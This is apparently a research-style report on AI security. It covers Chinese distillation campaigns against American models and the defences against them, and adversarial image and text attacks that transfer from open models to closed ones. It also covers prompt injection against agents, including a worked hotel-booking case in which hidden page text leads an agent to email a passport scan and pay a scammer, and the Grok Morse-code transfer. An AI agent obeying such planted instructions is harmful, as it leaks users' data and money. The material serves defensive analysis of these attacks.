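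The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* finds that Chinese researchers have published work on distilling reasoning from leading models, and in some cases on avoiding detection while doing so. Much of the work on avoiding detection comes from people affiliated with the military, the defence industry or the Chinese Academy of Sciences. These papers show the researchers' interest and ability, but they can't confirm any particular campaign.

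In September 2026 three American government agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, joined the accusers with a joint advisory on the bulk copying of American models by Chinese developers. The agencies name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun. They say these companies have extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They also reject DeepSeek's quoted training cost of $5.6 million because it leaves out the cost of the data obtained by distillation.

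At least one passage of the advisory can't be right as written. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled twelve American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. The twelve include GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which came out in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out at the end of September. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Even Claude 3.7, the oldest Claude model on the list, came out a month after R1. Only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps the model listed as "GPT-4 Mini" were available in time to help train the original R1.

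One innocent explanation is that DeepSeek kept using the V3 name for new versions through 2025, and the later ones could have been trained on GPT-5's outputs. In that case the agencies gave the wrong end date and treated several versions as one. Their list for Moonshot also oddly includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download under a permissive licence. The campaigns may still have happened, but these slips are a reason not to rely on the advisory for which model was trained on which other model's outputs.

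The accused companies DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the Associated Press's questions about the advisory, according to its story *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless, said that AI companies everywhere use distillation, and accused the United States of double standards. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that Washington has used distillation as a priority issue to align its agencies and legislators.

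Western critics also make the charge of double standards. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over its use of more than seven million pirated books, Computer Weekly notes. Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had trained models on OpenAI's output, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*.

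Critics also reasonably object to the word "attack", since nobody broke into Anthropic's servers or took its parameters. Google Threat Intelligence Group says such campaigns don't usually put ordinary users at risk. Buying answers through a reseller may only breach a contract, though paying with a stolen card is fraud. But even if an accuser is hypocritical, that has no bearing on whether the queries took place. Several developers report similar conduct, and the Chinese ministry's defence of distillation as common practice doesn't address the fake accounts. It is reasonable to conclude that bulk copying without permission is happening, even if some figures and attributions turn out to be wrong.

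### How much the copies owe to the originals

Even if every reported exchange took place, copying may not explain why Chinese models are good. The three agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, but five months earlier the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had made a weaker claim. He said copying lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026), though the copies don't reach the originals' full capabilities (Washington Examiner, *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, 2026).

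In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open model Olmo 3, independently estimated the number of tokens involved from Anthropic's February figures. He assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gave a total of 150 to 400 billion, nearly all of it for MiniMax and Moonshot. Olmo 3 used 20 billion tokens of fine-tuning data that its makers could have collected in this way. Lambert thought 150 to 400 billion tokens could meaningfully improve a model but were probably not a crucial factor. He expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect.

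The judgement on DeepSeek needs revising because, if Anthropic's September count is right, DeepSeek made about 80 times as many exchanges in two weeks of July as Anthropic had reported in February. On Lambert's assumptions, Alibaba's campaign alone would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens.

Lambert's other objection, which applies whatever the volume, is that the best models now owe much of their skill to reinforcement learning, in which a model has to generate its own attempts and learn from them. Generating these attempts takes most of the computing, and another model's attempts can't replace them. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* similarly argues that copied data mostly gives a model a starting point and that the large gains come afterwards. Lambert adds that training on a stronger model's answers sometimes makes the student worse. Still, another company's model can help with reinforcement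 learning by setting tasks and grading answers, as DeepSeek and Zhipu apparently had Claude do.

Anthropic says its own experiments found that distillation brings significant improvements with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. Such experiments show what copying can do for a student model, but they can't show how much a particular company gained or how well it would have done without copying.

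Spending data might help show whether a company learns from the leaders. Such a company should need fewer experiments of its own, so it should devote a larger share of its research computing to final training runs. Epoch AI checked this with figures that MiniMax and Z.ai published before their stock market listings. MiniMax's share fitted the prediction, but Z.ai's did not. Epoch AI called the result inconclusive because it had data on only three companies in all.

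Hacking tests give another reason for caution, because they show that the volume of copying is a poor guide to the resulting skill. Anthropic tested Zhipu's GLM-5.3 on building working attacks against the Chrome browser. It succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos, an Anthropic model with restricted access (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*). Yet Anthropic says it has seen no attempt to distil Mythos. Zhipu did collect answers to hacking exercises from another American company's top model, so copying may have helped. But on a second test, where GLM-5.3 succeeded 4 percent of the time, models from Moonshot and DeepSeek scored zero, although both companies had queried Claude far more than Zhipu had.

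Guesses about who needs to copy have also been wrong. Interconnect, a newsletter separate from Lambert's, argued that labs inside large Chinese technology groups would depend much less on distillation because their parent companies supply plenty of data. Anthropic later named Alibaba as the source of the largest campaign it had measured. Alibaba may need the data less than MiniMax does, but at this price a company could want it without needing it badly.

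### Defences against copying

In October 2026 Anthropic said that its newest safeguards had cut the amount of reasoning that copiers extract from Claude by about 90 to 99 percent. It also claimed that the safeguards wrongly flag legitimate use less than 0.1 percent of the time, according to *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times.

Anthropic uses several layers of safeguards against copying. Claude now summarises its reasoning before replying, which makes a transcript less useful for training, and Anthropic encrypts the full version. For new accounts on some models, Anthropic also prevents customers from editing the earlier part of a conversation, which copiers had done to make Claude reveal its reasoning. It uses classifiers to look for patterns of a copying campaign. When Anthropic suspects a network of accounts, it tries to trace the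 company behind it so that it can act against all of that company's accounts together.

The claimed reduction is large, but Anthropic measured it itself and can count only the copying it detects. The figure also covers only reasoning, and a copier can still collect final answers, code and records of how Claude uses tools, all of which are useful for training. Even after a 90 percent cut, a very large campaign may still collect enough to be useful.

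Copiers can also switch to models with weaker safeguards. Zhipu first tried to copy the hacking skills of Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, and gave up when the safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, expressly because they thought the protection was weaker. One company's defence may therefore only move the copying to other models, which is one reason the three agencies want developers to share what they know about suspicious accounts. Even with such sharing, a developer can do little about transcripts of real customers' conversations that middlemen record and sell.

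The agencies also recommend a more aggressive measure, in which a developer quietly gives suspected copiers altered answers or shallower reasoning, or passes them to a weaker model, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). This lowers the value of what the copier collects without prompting them to open a new account. But a legitimate customer wrongly marked as a copier would also get worse answers and not know it. The agencies advise telling safety researchers and outside evaluators when a model's behaviour changes, since hidden changes could spoil their tests.

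The protection also inconveniences honest customers in other ways. Anthropic warns developers whose software edits earlier turns that some of Claude's reasoning may be dropped from the conversation, which can significantly increase the amount Claude has to write. Toner (2026) described the general trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping products easy to use in testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee. A developer could end most direct copying by offering a model only to a few trusted partners, but it would lose most of its customers.

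### Bulk querying without the clever algorithms

These campaigns draw little on the research on extraction. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) found 97 papers that propose ways to copy a model's behaviour. Almost half target image classifiers. Researchers have put much effort into choosing inputs that reveal as much as possible about the target, so that they need fewer queries. Many also measure fidelity, how often the copy gives the same answer as the original, including when the original is wrong.

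A company building a commercial model wants good answers, whether or not they match Claude's, so it has no reason to reproduce Claude's mistakes. The campaigns collected ordinary text, whereas many attacks on classifiers use the probability the target assigns to each possible answer. At a few cents per exchange, a company can afford to ask millions of questions instead of searching for the most informative thousand.

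Copiers have found ingenious ways to get accounts, replace them after a ban and make a model show its hidden reasoning, but these problems matter less in the papers. The company that tested 12,000 techniques did run an experiment, but its aim was to find out which requests would get past Anthropic's protections.

That could change as campaigns grow and defences improve. Halving the queries in the February campaigns would have saved the three companies a combined $0.7 million to $1.8 million or so at list price, before any reseller's discount. The same reduction would have saved Alibaba roughly $7 million to $17 million, enough to pay for some research. If bans and identity checks make each exchange more expensive, methods that need fewer exchanges will become more attractive.

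## Open weights and attacks built on a stand-in model

Account bans and identity checks can't stop someone who has downloaded a model. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu all publish the parameters of some of their models, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them. An attacker who does this has white-box access, including gradients, and can make as many attempts as their computers allow without a provider monitoring the logs.

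### How a gradient guides the search

In the basic evasion problem, x is the original input, such as the colour values of a photograph, and f is the model. The attacker looks for a change, δ, that satisfies

f(x + δ) = y*, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

where y* is the output the attacker wants and ε is the most that any single number in the input may change. Without this limit, the attacker could simply swap the photograph for another one. Researchers often set ε between 4/255 and 16/255, where 255 is the full range of a colour value. At 16/255, each value can shift by about 6 percent of the range, which may leave a faint texture on the picture.

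A small colour image, 224 pixels on each side, consists of 150,528 numbers. An attacker who could only query the model might change each number in turn and observe the effect, which would take about 150,000 queries per round. With the parameters, the attacker can calculate the effect of every number at once, called the gradient, in one backward pass through the network. The attacker moves all the numbers slightly in the direction that helps the attack, then recalculates the gradient because the best direction changes as the image does. They repeat this many times, trimming any change that exceeds ε.

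Tiny changes can have a large effect because there are so many of them. If gᵢ is the gradient for number i, moving every number by ε in its helpful direction raises the score of the wanted output by roughly

ε × (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|)

With 150,000 terms, the total can be large even if nobody would notice any one change.

Text is harder to search, because an attacker can't change a word by 1 percent. The attacker can use the gradient only to pick promising replacement words, and then has to test them. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) measured how much the gradient helps with prompt injection in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. They attacked Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, while it acted as an agent in simulated office software. In the two settings where they made the comparison, attacks built from random replacements succeeded about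 33 percent of the time, and attacks guided by gradients about 25 percent. For text, being able to try thousands of variations unobserved may help an attacker more than the gradient does.

### When the product runs the open model

Open weights help an attacker most when the targeted product runs the same model the attacker has downloaded. The chance of success, p, rises because the attacker can test attacks on an exact copy. The cost per target, c, and the expected loss from getting caught, L, both fall because the product's owner sees only the finished attack.

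The number of targets, n, can rise too. If several hundred companies use the same open model to read incoming email, one attack may work against all of them. A popular open model could easily supply the 423 targets that the research attack needed to beat the crude one in the worked case.

An attacker with an exact copy of the model can still fail, because they may not know the product's instructions, tools or filters. Even when Hofer and colleagues gave their attacker full knowledge of these, the gradient attack on Qwen3-4B succeeded in only 23 percent of attempts when tuned to one known task, and in 24 percent when a single attack was tuned to work across many tasks. The second figure matters more for large-scale crime, since a criminal seldom knows what a stranger will ask an agent to do.

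### Fine-tuned descendants

Many companies fine-tune an open model on their own data. The attacker then has to work out which model the company started from, which adds to the fixed cost, F. Fine-tuning may also break the attack, which lowers p. The attacker still prepares in private, so c and L stay low.

These descendants may be common, since nearly half of the respondents to Grosse and colleagues' survey further trained third-party models. Where the original model was public, an attacker could get much closer to white-box access than the survey's figure of about 4 percent suggests.

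How well an attack works after the extra training varies widely. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) tested models that developers had trained to resist injection. An attack tuned on a defended version of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, succeeded 63.9 percent of the time against a related model with a similar defence. A little more tuning on the second model's own parameters raised that to 78.3 percent. But the attacker needed copies of the first model saved partway through its defensive training, which a company may not publish. An ordinary gradient attack failed every time, and so did attacks tuned on models from the unrelated Mistral and Qwen families.

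*Snare* (2026) reports almost no transfer of attacks in either direction between a base model and a version adapted with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added parameters. But *Snare* is about adapting models to defeat this kind of attack, so fine-tuning a model for another purpose, such as answering questions about a company's products, can't be assumed to give the same protection.

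Hofer and colleagues also tried attacks tuned on Qwen3-4B against larger models from the same family. The larger models were not built from Qwen3-4B, but they share its developer and probably much of its training. The attacks worked 22 to 36 percent of the time on the larger models, compared with 48 to 61 percent on Qwen3-4B.

### Closed models and doctored images

An attacker who targets a closed model such as GPT or Claude has to develop the attack on a surrogate model and rely on it transferring to the target. The attacker can still prepare in private, so c and L stay low. The main uncertainty is p, which has become surprisingly high for images.

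Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, altered photographs so that a model would describe each one as a different picture. They used five open stand-in models, including three versions of CLIP, which matches images with captions. In August 2026 they tested the attack on five recent commercial models, using 1,000 pairs of images for each.

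| Target | Success of the better older attack | Success of the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% |

*One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported similar results with only three CLIP surrogates. Its attack succeeded 77 percent of the time on average across ten commercial models. A 2025 method that used the same surrogates succeeded 36 percent of the time, so the improvement came from better algorithms. Each image took about four minutes on one consumer graphics card, which would cost about 3 cents at an illustrative rental price of 50 cents an hour. Both teams published their code, which lowers F for anyone who wants to repeat the work.

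One reason for the high success rates may be that many models read images through a component like CLIP, so a closed product can share weaknesses with an open one. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), a study of attacks on shopping agents, gives some preliminary support. An attack that succeeded 82 percent of the time against a CLIP component succeeded only 39 to 52 percent of the time against three alternatives. Attacks on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, also worked better when built on more surrogates, succeeding 13 to 16 percent of the time with one and 41 percent with two, though adding two more raised the rate by only four points.

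The headline rates depend heavily on what counts as success. Jia and colleagues and Nie and colleagues both had an AI model compare the target's description of the doctored image with its description of the intended one. They counted a similarity score of about 0.5 or higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, as a success. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) also reports results at a threshold of 0.8. At that threshold, the 2025 method that Nie and colleagues used for comparison succeeded 2 percent of the time on GPT-5.4, compared with the 29 percent they had measured at the lower threshold. The paper's own, stronger attack succeeded about 18 percent of the time on GPT-5.4 and 25 to 31 percent on two Claude models. The two tests may differ in other ways, but a fraudster who needs a model to read a particular name or price should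 expect a success rate closer to the stricter figures.

An attacker who only wants a model to overlook something has an easier task. Nie and colleagues asked models whether photographs contained violence, sexual content, shocking content or illegal activity. Their changes to the photographs cut GPT-5.5's detection rate from 76 percent to 9 percent, and Claude Opus 4.8's from 66 percent to 1 percent. Someone who posts banned images could make money by altering them this way, but the images would be less likely to get past layered defences like Facebook's than to fool a single model.

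Image attacks have also worked on deployed products. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows GPT-5, Gemini and Claude misdescribing doctored images in their ordinary browser versions. All three described a picture of a pizza in terms of elephants. These examples were selected, so they can't give a success rate, but they meet the second grade of evidence, success against a deployed product. They don't show that criminals use the method.

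### Closed models and text

Text-based attacks transfer between models much less reliably. In 2023 Zou and colleagues drew wide attention by showing that odd-looking strings of text, tuned on open models, could make closed chatbots answer requests they would normally refuse. One string could work on many requests and several models.

Later tests have given inconsistent results. *TAO-Attack* (2026) followed the 2023 set-up with a newer algorithm and succeeded 82 percent of the time against GPT-3.5 Turbo, but its success rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models were low. *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that transferred strings succeeded only 15.5 percent of the time on GPT-3.5 and 17 percent on GPT-4. According to *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025), success depends on the model, the request and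 the string. Strings tuned on a model with stricter safety training also transferred better to a laxer one than the other way round.

The 82 percent may be partly due to the choice of stand-in model, Vicuna, whose makers trained it on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. If training on a closed model's answers makes another model a better stand-in for it, unauthorised distillation could help attackers as well as competitors, at least when the copier publishes its model's weights.

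Hofer and colleagues found that prompt injection strings transferred poorly to closed models. Strings that had already worked on Qwen3-4B succeeded less than 2 percent of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The highest success rate was 7.7 percent, on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Making a string for a single task took about an hour and a half on a data-centre graphics processor, and making one meant to work on many tasks took about 22 hours.

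Hofer and colleagues also attacked GPT-5 by having another copy of it write and refine plain-language instructions. This attack worked in nearly 5 percent of attempts, and one version succeeded at least once on 30 percent of the task combinations. It was also faster to run. An attacker who can query the target therefore has an easier route than transferring strings from a small open model. A larger surrogate might do better than Qwen3-4B, which is far smaller than GPT-5, but its gradients would take more computation.

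### How far open models lag behind

Epoch AI found in May that the best open models have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. For each day up to 28 May, it took the best open model and looked for the last date on which no closed model was significantly better. It measured ability with an index that combines many benchmarks, on which the average gap was 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In an earlier study covering January 2023 to October 2025, the lag was three months.

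The true lag may be longer. If the open model has to score strictly higher than the closed one, the figure rises to six months. Open models also tend to do worse on private tests, and developers sometimes hold back their best closed models. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, argues that the gap is almost twice what public benchmarks show. The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, includes an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months for hacking.

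None of these figures directly predicts how well an attack will transfer. The image attacks fooled leading closed models using small surrogates far behind the frontier, so a shorter lag would make little difference for images. Hofer and colleagues' text attacks depended more on whether the surrogate and the target came from the same model family.

The lag matters more because it affects which models businesses run. When a free model is only a few months behind, a company has less reason to pay for a closed one, and more valuable products end up running on models that attackers can download, so V and n rise together. Attackers can study some of these models without a data centre. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models from a year or less before.

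### What a defender gains from secrecy

Publishing a model exposes its parameters, while a company that keeps its model closed can choose how much to reveal about its defences. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) measured what an attacker gains from knowing only whether the target has been hardened against doctored inputs. They ran nine transfer attacks on 181 image classifiers, including those they used as stand-ins. Attackers generally did better when the stand-in matched the target, meaning that both were hardened or neither was.

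One attack tested on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, shows the pattern. The figures are the share of images that the target model got wrong.

| | Ordinary target | Hardened target |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 24.2% | 28.3% |
| Attack built on an ordinary surrogate | 58.2% | 30.0% |
| Attack built on a hardened surrogate | 34.8% | 36.4% |

Against a hardened target, attacks built on an ordinary surrogate add fewer than 2 points of error, while those built on a hardened surrogate add about 8. An attacker who doesn't know which kind of target to expect can guess, and "hardened" is usually the better guess, so knowing is less valuable than it looks.

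Fenaux and colleagues used game theory to calculate how much a defender gains by keeping its choice of model secret. If the defender discloses nothing, its best policy in this example is to use an ordinary model about 22 percent of the time, so that the attacker can't be sure which model it faces. The expected error is then 36.07 percent. If the defender announces a hardened model, the attacker matches it and the error rises by about a third of a point, to 36.41 percent.

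Across the nine attacks and two sets of images, disclosure hurt the defender in 11 of 18 cases, by at most 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose the best of the nine attacks, disclosure made no difference on one set and hurt the defender by 0.18 points on the other. Fenaux and colleagues correctly conclude that transparency can conflict with security, but the conflict they measured is very small. Their experiment covers only image classifiers and the disclosure of a single fact, whereas publishing a model's parameters reveals far more.

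### Filters, updates and testing by defenders

Companies with closed models can filter inputs and replace the model at any time. Jia and colleagues tested six ways of cleaning an image before it reaches the model, including compression and blurring. On a smaller sample, their attack succeeded 85.5 percent of the time against six commercial models without cleaning, and 68.8 percent on average with it. The most effective method reduced this to 58.7 percent. Smaller image changes weakened attacks more in Nie and colleagues' tests, where halving the limit on changes, ε, from 16/255 to 8/255 cut average success from 81 percent to 48 percent, but a defender can't impose that limit on an attacker who is willing to leave a visible texture in the image.

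Model updates have given limited protection against these attacks. The success rate of the attack by Jia and colleagues fell from 70 percent on GPT-5.5 to 61 percent on GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 82 percent on Claude Opus 4.8 to 76 percent on Claude Opus 5, but it rose from 78 percent on Gemini 3.5 Flash to 81 percent on 3.7 Flash. Results were more encouraging for a different kind of attack, which alters images and text together. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) found that small models in the GPT-5 series resisted it better than those in the GPT-4.1 series.

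Defenders can use open weights too. A company can attack its own copy of a model before customers depend on it, if it trusts that nobody has tampered with the download. Fenaux and colleagues could compare more than 80 hardened models only because researchers had published them.

This testing helps only if defenders attack as well as a competent adversary would. Fenaux and colleagues point out that earlier studies of transfer had used only ordinary surrogates, even against hardened targets. On one set of images, the best attack built on an ordinary surrogate raised hardened models' error by 4.6 points, while the best attack built on a hardened surrogate raised it by 17.2. A tester who used only ordinary surrogates would have underestimated the added error by a factor of almost four.

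## Agents whose mistakes have consequences

Most of those tests ended with a wrong description, such as a chatbot mistaking a pizza for elephants, and nobody lost money. An agent acts on what it reads and sees, so a similar mistake can lead it to send a file, run code or pay a stranger. The attacker may not need a better trick, because the agent's permissions raise V, the gain from a success. Mayur Sewani of the security firm Forcepoint says in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* that "the impact scales with AI privilege." He considers a browser assistant that can only summarise pages low-risk.

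An attack can become profitable when agents are able to make payments, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a criminal spends $1,000 on building a web page with hidden instructions and getting agents to visit it. Ten thousand agents read the page, and 0.5 percent of them, or 50, follow the instructions. If the agents can only write summaries, and each slanted summary earns the criminal 10 cents in advertising, the page brings in $5 and the criminal loses $995. If the agents can also make payments, and the criminal keeps $300 from each success, the same page brings in $15,000, for a profit of $14,000.

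### A booking that goes wrong

Imagine an agent that can browse the web, read and send its user's email, and pay with a saved card. The user asks it to book a hotel room in Lisbon for under €400, and it opens the page of what looks like a small hotel. The page includes a paragraph that human visitors can't see, written as if it were the hotel's booking procedure. According to it, guests must email a copy of their passport and pay a €90 deposit through a separate link.

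The user's request and the contents of the page both reach the model as text, and the model has no reliable way to tell instructions from material it is only meant to read. It therefore treats the paragraph as part of the job, searches the mailbox and finds a passport scan that the user once sent to an airline. The user loses nothing until the agent emails the scan to the criminal, which it can do only because it has permission to send mail. Because the agent also has permission to pay, the user then loses another €90. If the agent goes on to book a real room elsewhere, the user may not notice for weeks.

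Requiring the user's confirmation before any email to a new address or payment to a new recipient could stop both losses. The confirmation request should show the address, attachment and payee exactly as they appear in the mail program and the bank's records. If the agent writes the request, it may ask only whether to complete the hotel's booking requirements, and most people would say yes.

Taking away an agent's permission to send mail wouldn't fully protect the mailbox, because an agent that can read mail and open any web address can leak a message by putting its text in the address. Some leaks also require no action by the user. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that came to light in mid-2025. An email containing the right instructions could make Copilot pass on sensitive data.

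### When plain language isn't enough

The hidden paragraph in the hotel example is ordinary prose that anyone could write in ten minutes. Altering an image or computing a string of characters takes much more work, so an attacker has reason to do either only where prose fails.

One possible advantage of hiding an instruction in an altered picture is that people won't notice it. This matters little on many web pages, where the page's author can already hide text from people but leave it readable to software that reads the page's code. But some agents work mainly from screenshots and see roughly what a person would see, so any text meant for them has to be visible. An altered picture can give them an instruction while still looking like an ordinary picture to people. This method also suits attackers who can upload a photo but can't edit the page around it, such as sellers on a shopping site.

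Filters give attackers another reason to move beyond plain text, though attackers tend to try simple disguises first. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, has found real attackers splitting commands into pieces, encoding them, and replacing letters with lookalikes from other alphabets. Optimised text can be easier to catch than ordinary text because it often looks like gibberish, and Chhabra and colleagues point out that a filter can flag text that is statistically too odd. A filter that reads only text has much more trouble catching an altered image.

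Training a model to resist injection should also make computed attacks more attractive, because simple commands stop working. Computed attacks can succeed if the attacker has the parameters of a closely related model. Against GPT-5, though, Hofer and colleagues did better with refined plain-language instructions than with computed strings.

A spoken command is harder to hide than text because a person near the agent can hear it too. Chhabra and colleagues report that researchers have blended instructions into a recording by making small changes to it.

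### Altered images against agents

In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) attacked agents that operate a Windows computer. Such an agent takes a screenshot, a separate program marks the buttons and text on it, and the model then writes code for the next action. The researchers altered a patch covering about a seventh of the screen, either in the desktop wallpaper or in a social media post. They had white-box access to the model, Llama 3.2 Vision, and adjusted the patch until the model wrote a complete malicious program, which either overloaded the computer's memory or opened a pornographic website.

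A patch tuned for one request and one screen always worked on that pair. It often worked with other requests, but it failed every time the icons moved or different posts appeared around it. Patches tuned on 12 requests and 12 screens together worked every time on new requests and screens when the model always chose its most likely next word, and 75 to 90 percent of the time when it chose more randomly. They worked 38 to 67 percent of the time when the agent reached an unfamiliar social media page after several steps of browsing.

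Changing the model was a bigger obstacle to the attack. Aichberger and colleagues tuned one patch on three versions of Llama 3.2, and it worked at least 92 percent of the time on each. It largely failed on a fourth version, even though one of the first three was that same model with extra training. The researchers argue that if agents reach hundreds of millions of users, a success rate of one in a million would still compromise hundreds of computers. That estimate assumes that every user's agent comes across the image.

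Han, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker a more modest goal in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*. The attacker is someone like a dishonest seller, who can upload a product photo and wants shopping agents to choose that product. The agent labels the items on a page with numbers or letters and the model picks one, so the photo has to make the model choose its product over the competing ones. It has to do this wherever it appears, because its label changes when the page is rearranged.

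The researchers tuned each photo on many rearranged versions of a page. An agent's software discards most of what the model writes and keeps only a short command, such as a click on item 3, so they concentrated on the words that determine the click. This raised the average success rate from 70.4 to 91.9 percent. In full shopping and booking tasks, one of the agents made the purchase, booking or choice of provider the attacker wanted in 86.9 percent of attempts.

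For comparison, Han and colleagues put plain-language instructions in the text of the attacker's listing, which worked only 5 to 10 percent of the time. This is the best evidence here that an altered image can work better than text. The comparison isn't completely fair, because they tuned each image to its target but adapted the instructions from an attack designed for filling in forms. A seller who kept rewriting the text might do better. The models were open and mostly small, and several were already old by 2026. The researchers used real shopping and booking sites but swapped the images inside their own browser, so no seller or customer was involved.

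Their photos transferred well to related models but poorly to unrelated ones. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, by contrast, found that attacks transferred well between model families.

| Attack | Models it was tuned on | Related models | Other families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen patch (Aichberger and colleagues) | 92–100% | Largely failed on the one tested | – |
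| Product photo (Han and colleagues) | 85.4–96.2% | 81.2–93.5% | 4.5–23.8% |
| Attack page (*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026)) | Only successful pages counted | – | 80.1–97.2% |

The last row leaves out pages that had failed on the first model, Qwen3-VL-8B. But at least 133 of the 180 pages had succeeded for each defence and type of agent, so even in the worst case roughly 59 percent of all 180 pages would transfer. One likely reason for the gap is that a whole page can carry a message any capable model can interpret, whereas an altered photo exploits quirks in how one family of models processes images.

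The altered photographs in the previous section fooled closed models from other families, and *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports the same for images made using public CLIP models. These attacks only had to make a model misdescribe an image. Making an unfamiliar model write a particular program is much harder, but a fraudster might not need to do that if a shopping agent will buy whatever it has misidentified. The paper also suggests a possible defence, since all the models could identify the altered image when they were shown it with the original and asked which was altered. However, a real agent seldom has the original to compare.

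### What attackers have used so far

Researchers regularly break deployed agents. In July 2026, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) counted four teams doing so within ten days, with targets that included Anthropic's Claude for Chrome. Security consultants at Blue41 found that a bank transfer of €0.02 could carry instructions into the AI assistant of Bunq, a Dutch bank with more than 20 million customers. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) explains that the customer only has to ask about recent transactions for the assistant to deliver a convincing phishing message. The attack costs just two cents per target, but Blue41 was testing the product, so the case counts as success against a deployed product, not use by an adversary. EchoLeak belongs in the same grade, because researchers found it and Microsoft said it knew of no affected customers.

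To see what real attackers were doing, Google searched monthly copies of the public web, each covering 2 to 3 billion pages, for known injection phrases. A model sorted the results and people checked them. Most were pranks, messages telling AI systems to stay away, or attempts to make an assistant recommend a business. A small number aimed to steal data or delete files, and these looked like experiments. Google saw little sign of the advanced methods that researchers published in 2025. Malicious cases rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026, but the starting number may have been very small.

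Criminals have begun trying to make money from attacks on AI agents. Unit 42 found a scam advertisement for "military glasses" that contained 24 attempts to get an AI ad checker to approve it. Forcepoint found ten sets of planted instructions aimed at fraud, destruction or theft of access keys, and Zscaler, another security company, documented two campaigns. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports that one of them posed as software documentation to run a payment scam. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for these attacks. These findings show intent but don't establish that anyone has been harmed, and Unit 42 knows of no confirmed success against a deployed ad checker.

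The clearest loss came in May 2026. Bankr, a cryptocurrency service, creates a wallet for every X account that deals with it, and its bot trades on plain-language orders. One of those accounts belonged to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. An attacker asked Grok to translate a message in Morse code. Grok's public reply contained an order to transfer 3 billion DRB tokens, and Bankr's bot carried it out.

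Grok's wallet could make the transfer because it held a membership token that unlocked more powers. Attack of the Fanboy's *X user asked Grok to translate a Morse code message* says the attacker sent the token as a gift, while The Insider's *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте, спрятав команду для ИИ-бота Grok* says the attacker discovered that Grok already had it. The stolen cryptocurrency was worth about $174,000 to $200,000, but Bankr's team said about 80 percent of the money came back, so the attacker kept at most about $35,000 to $40,000.

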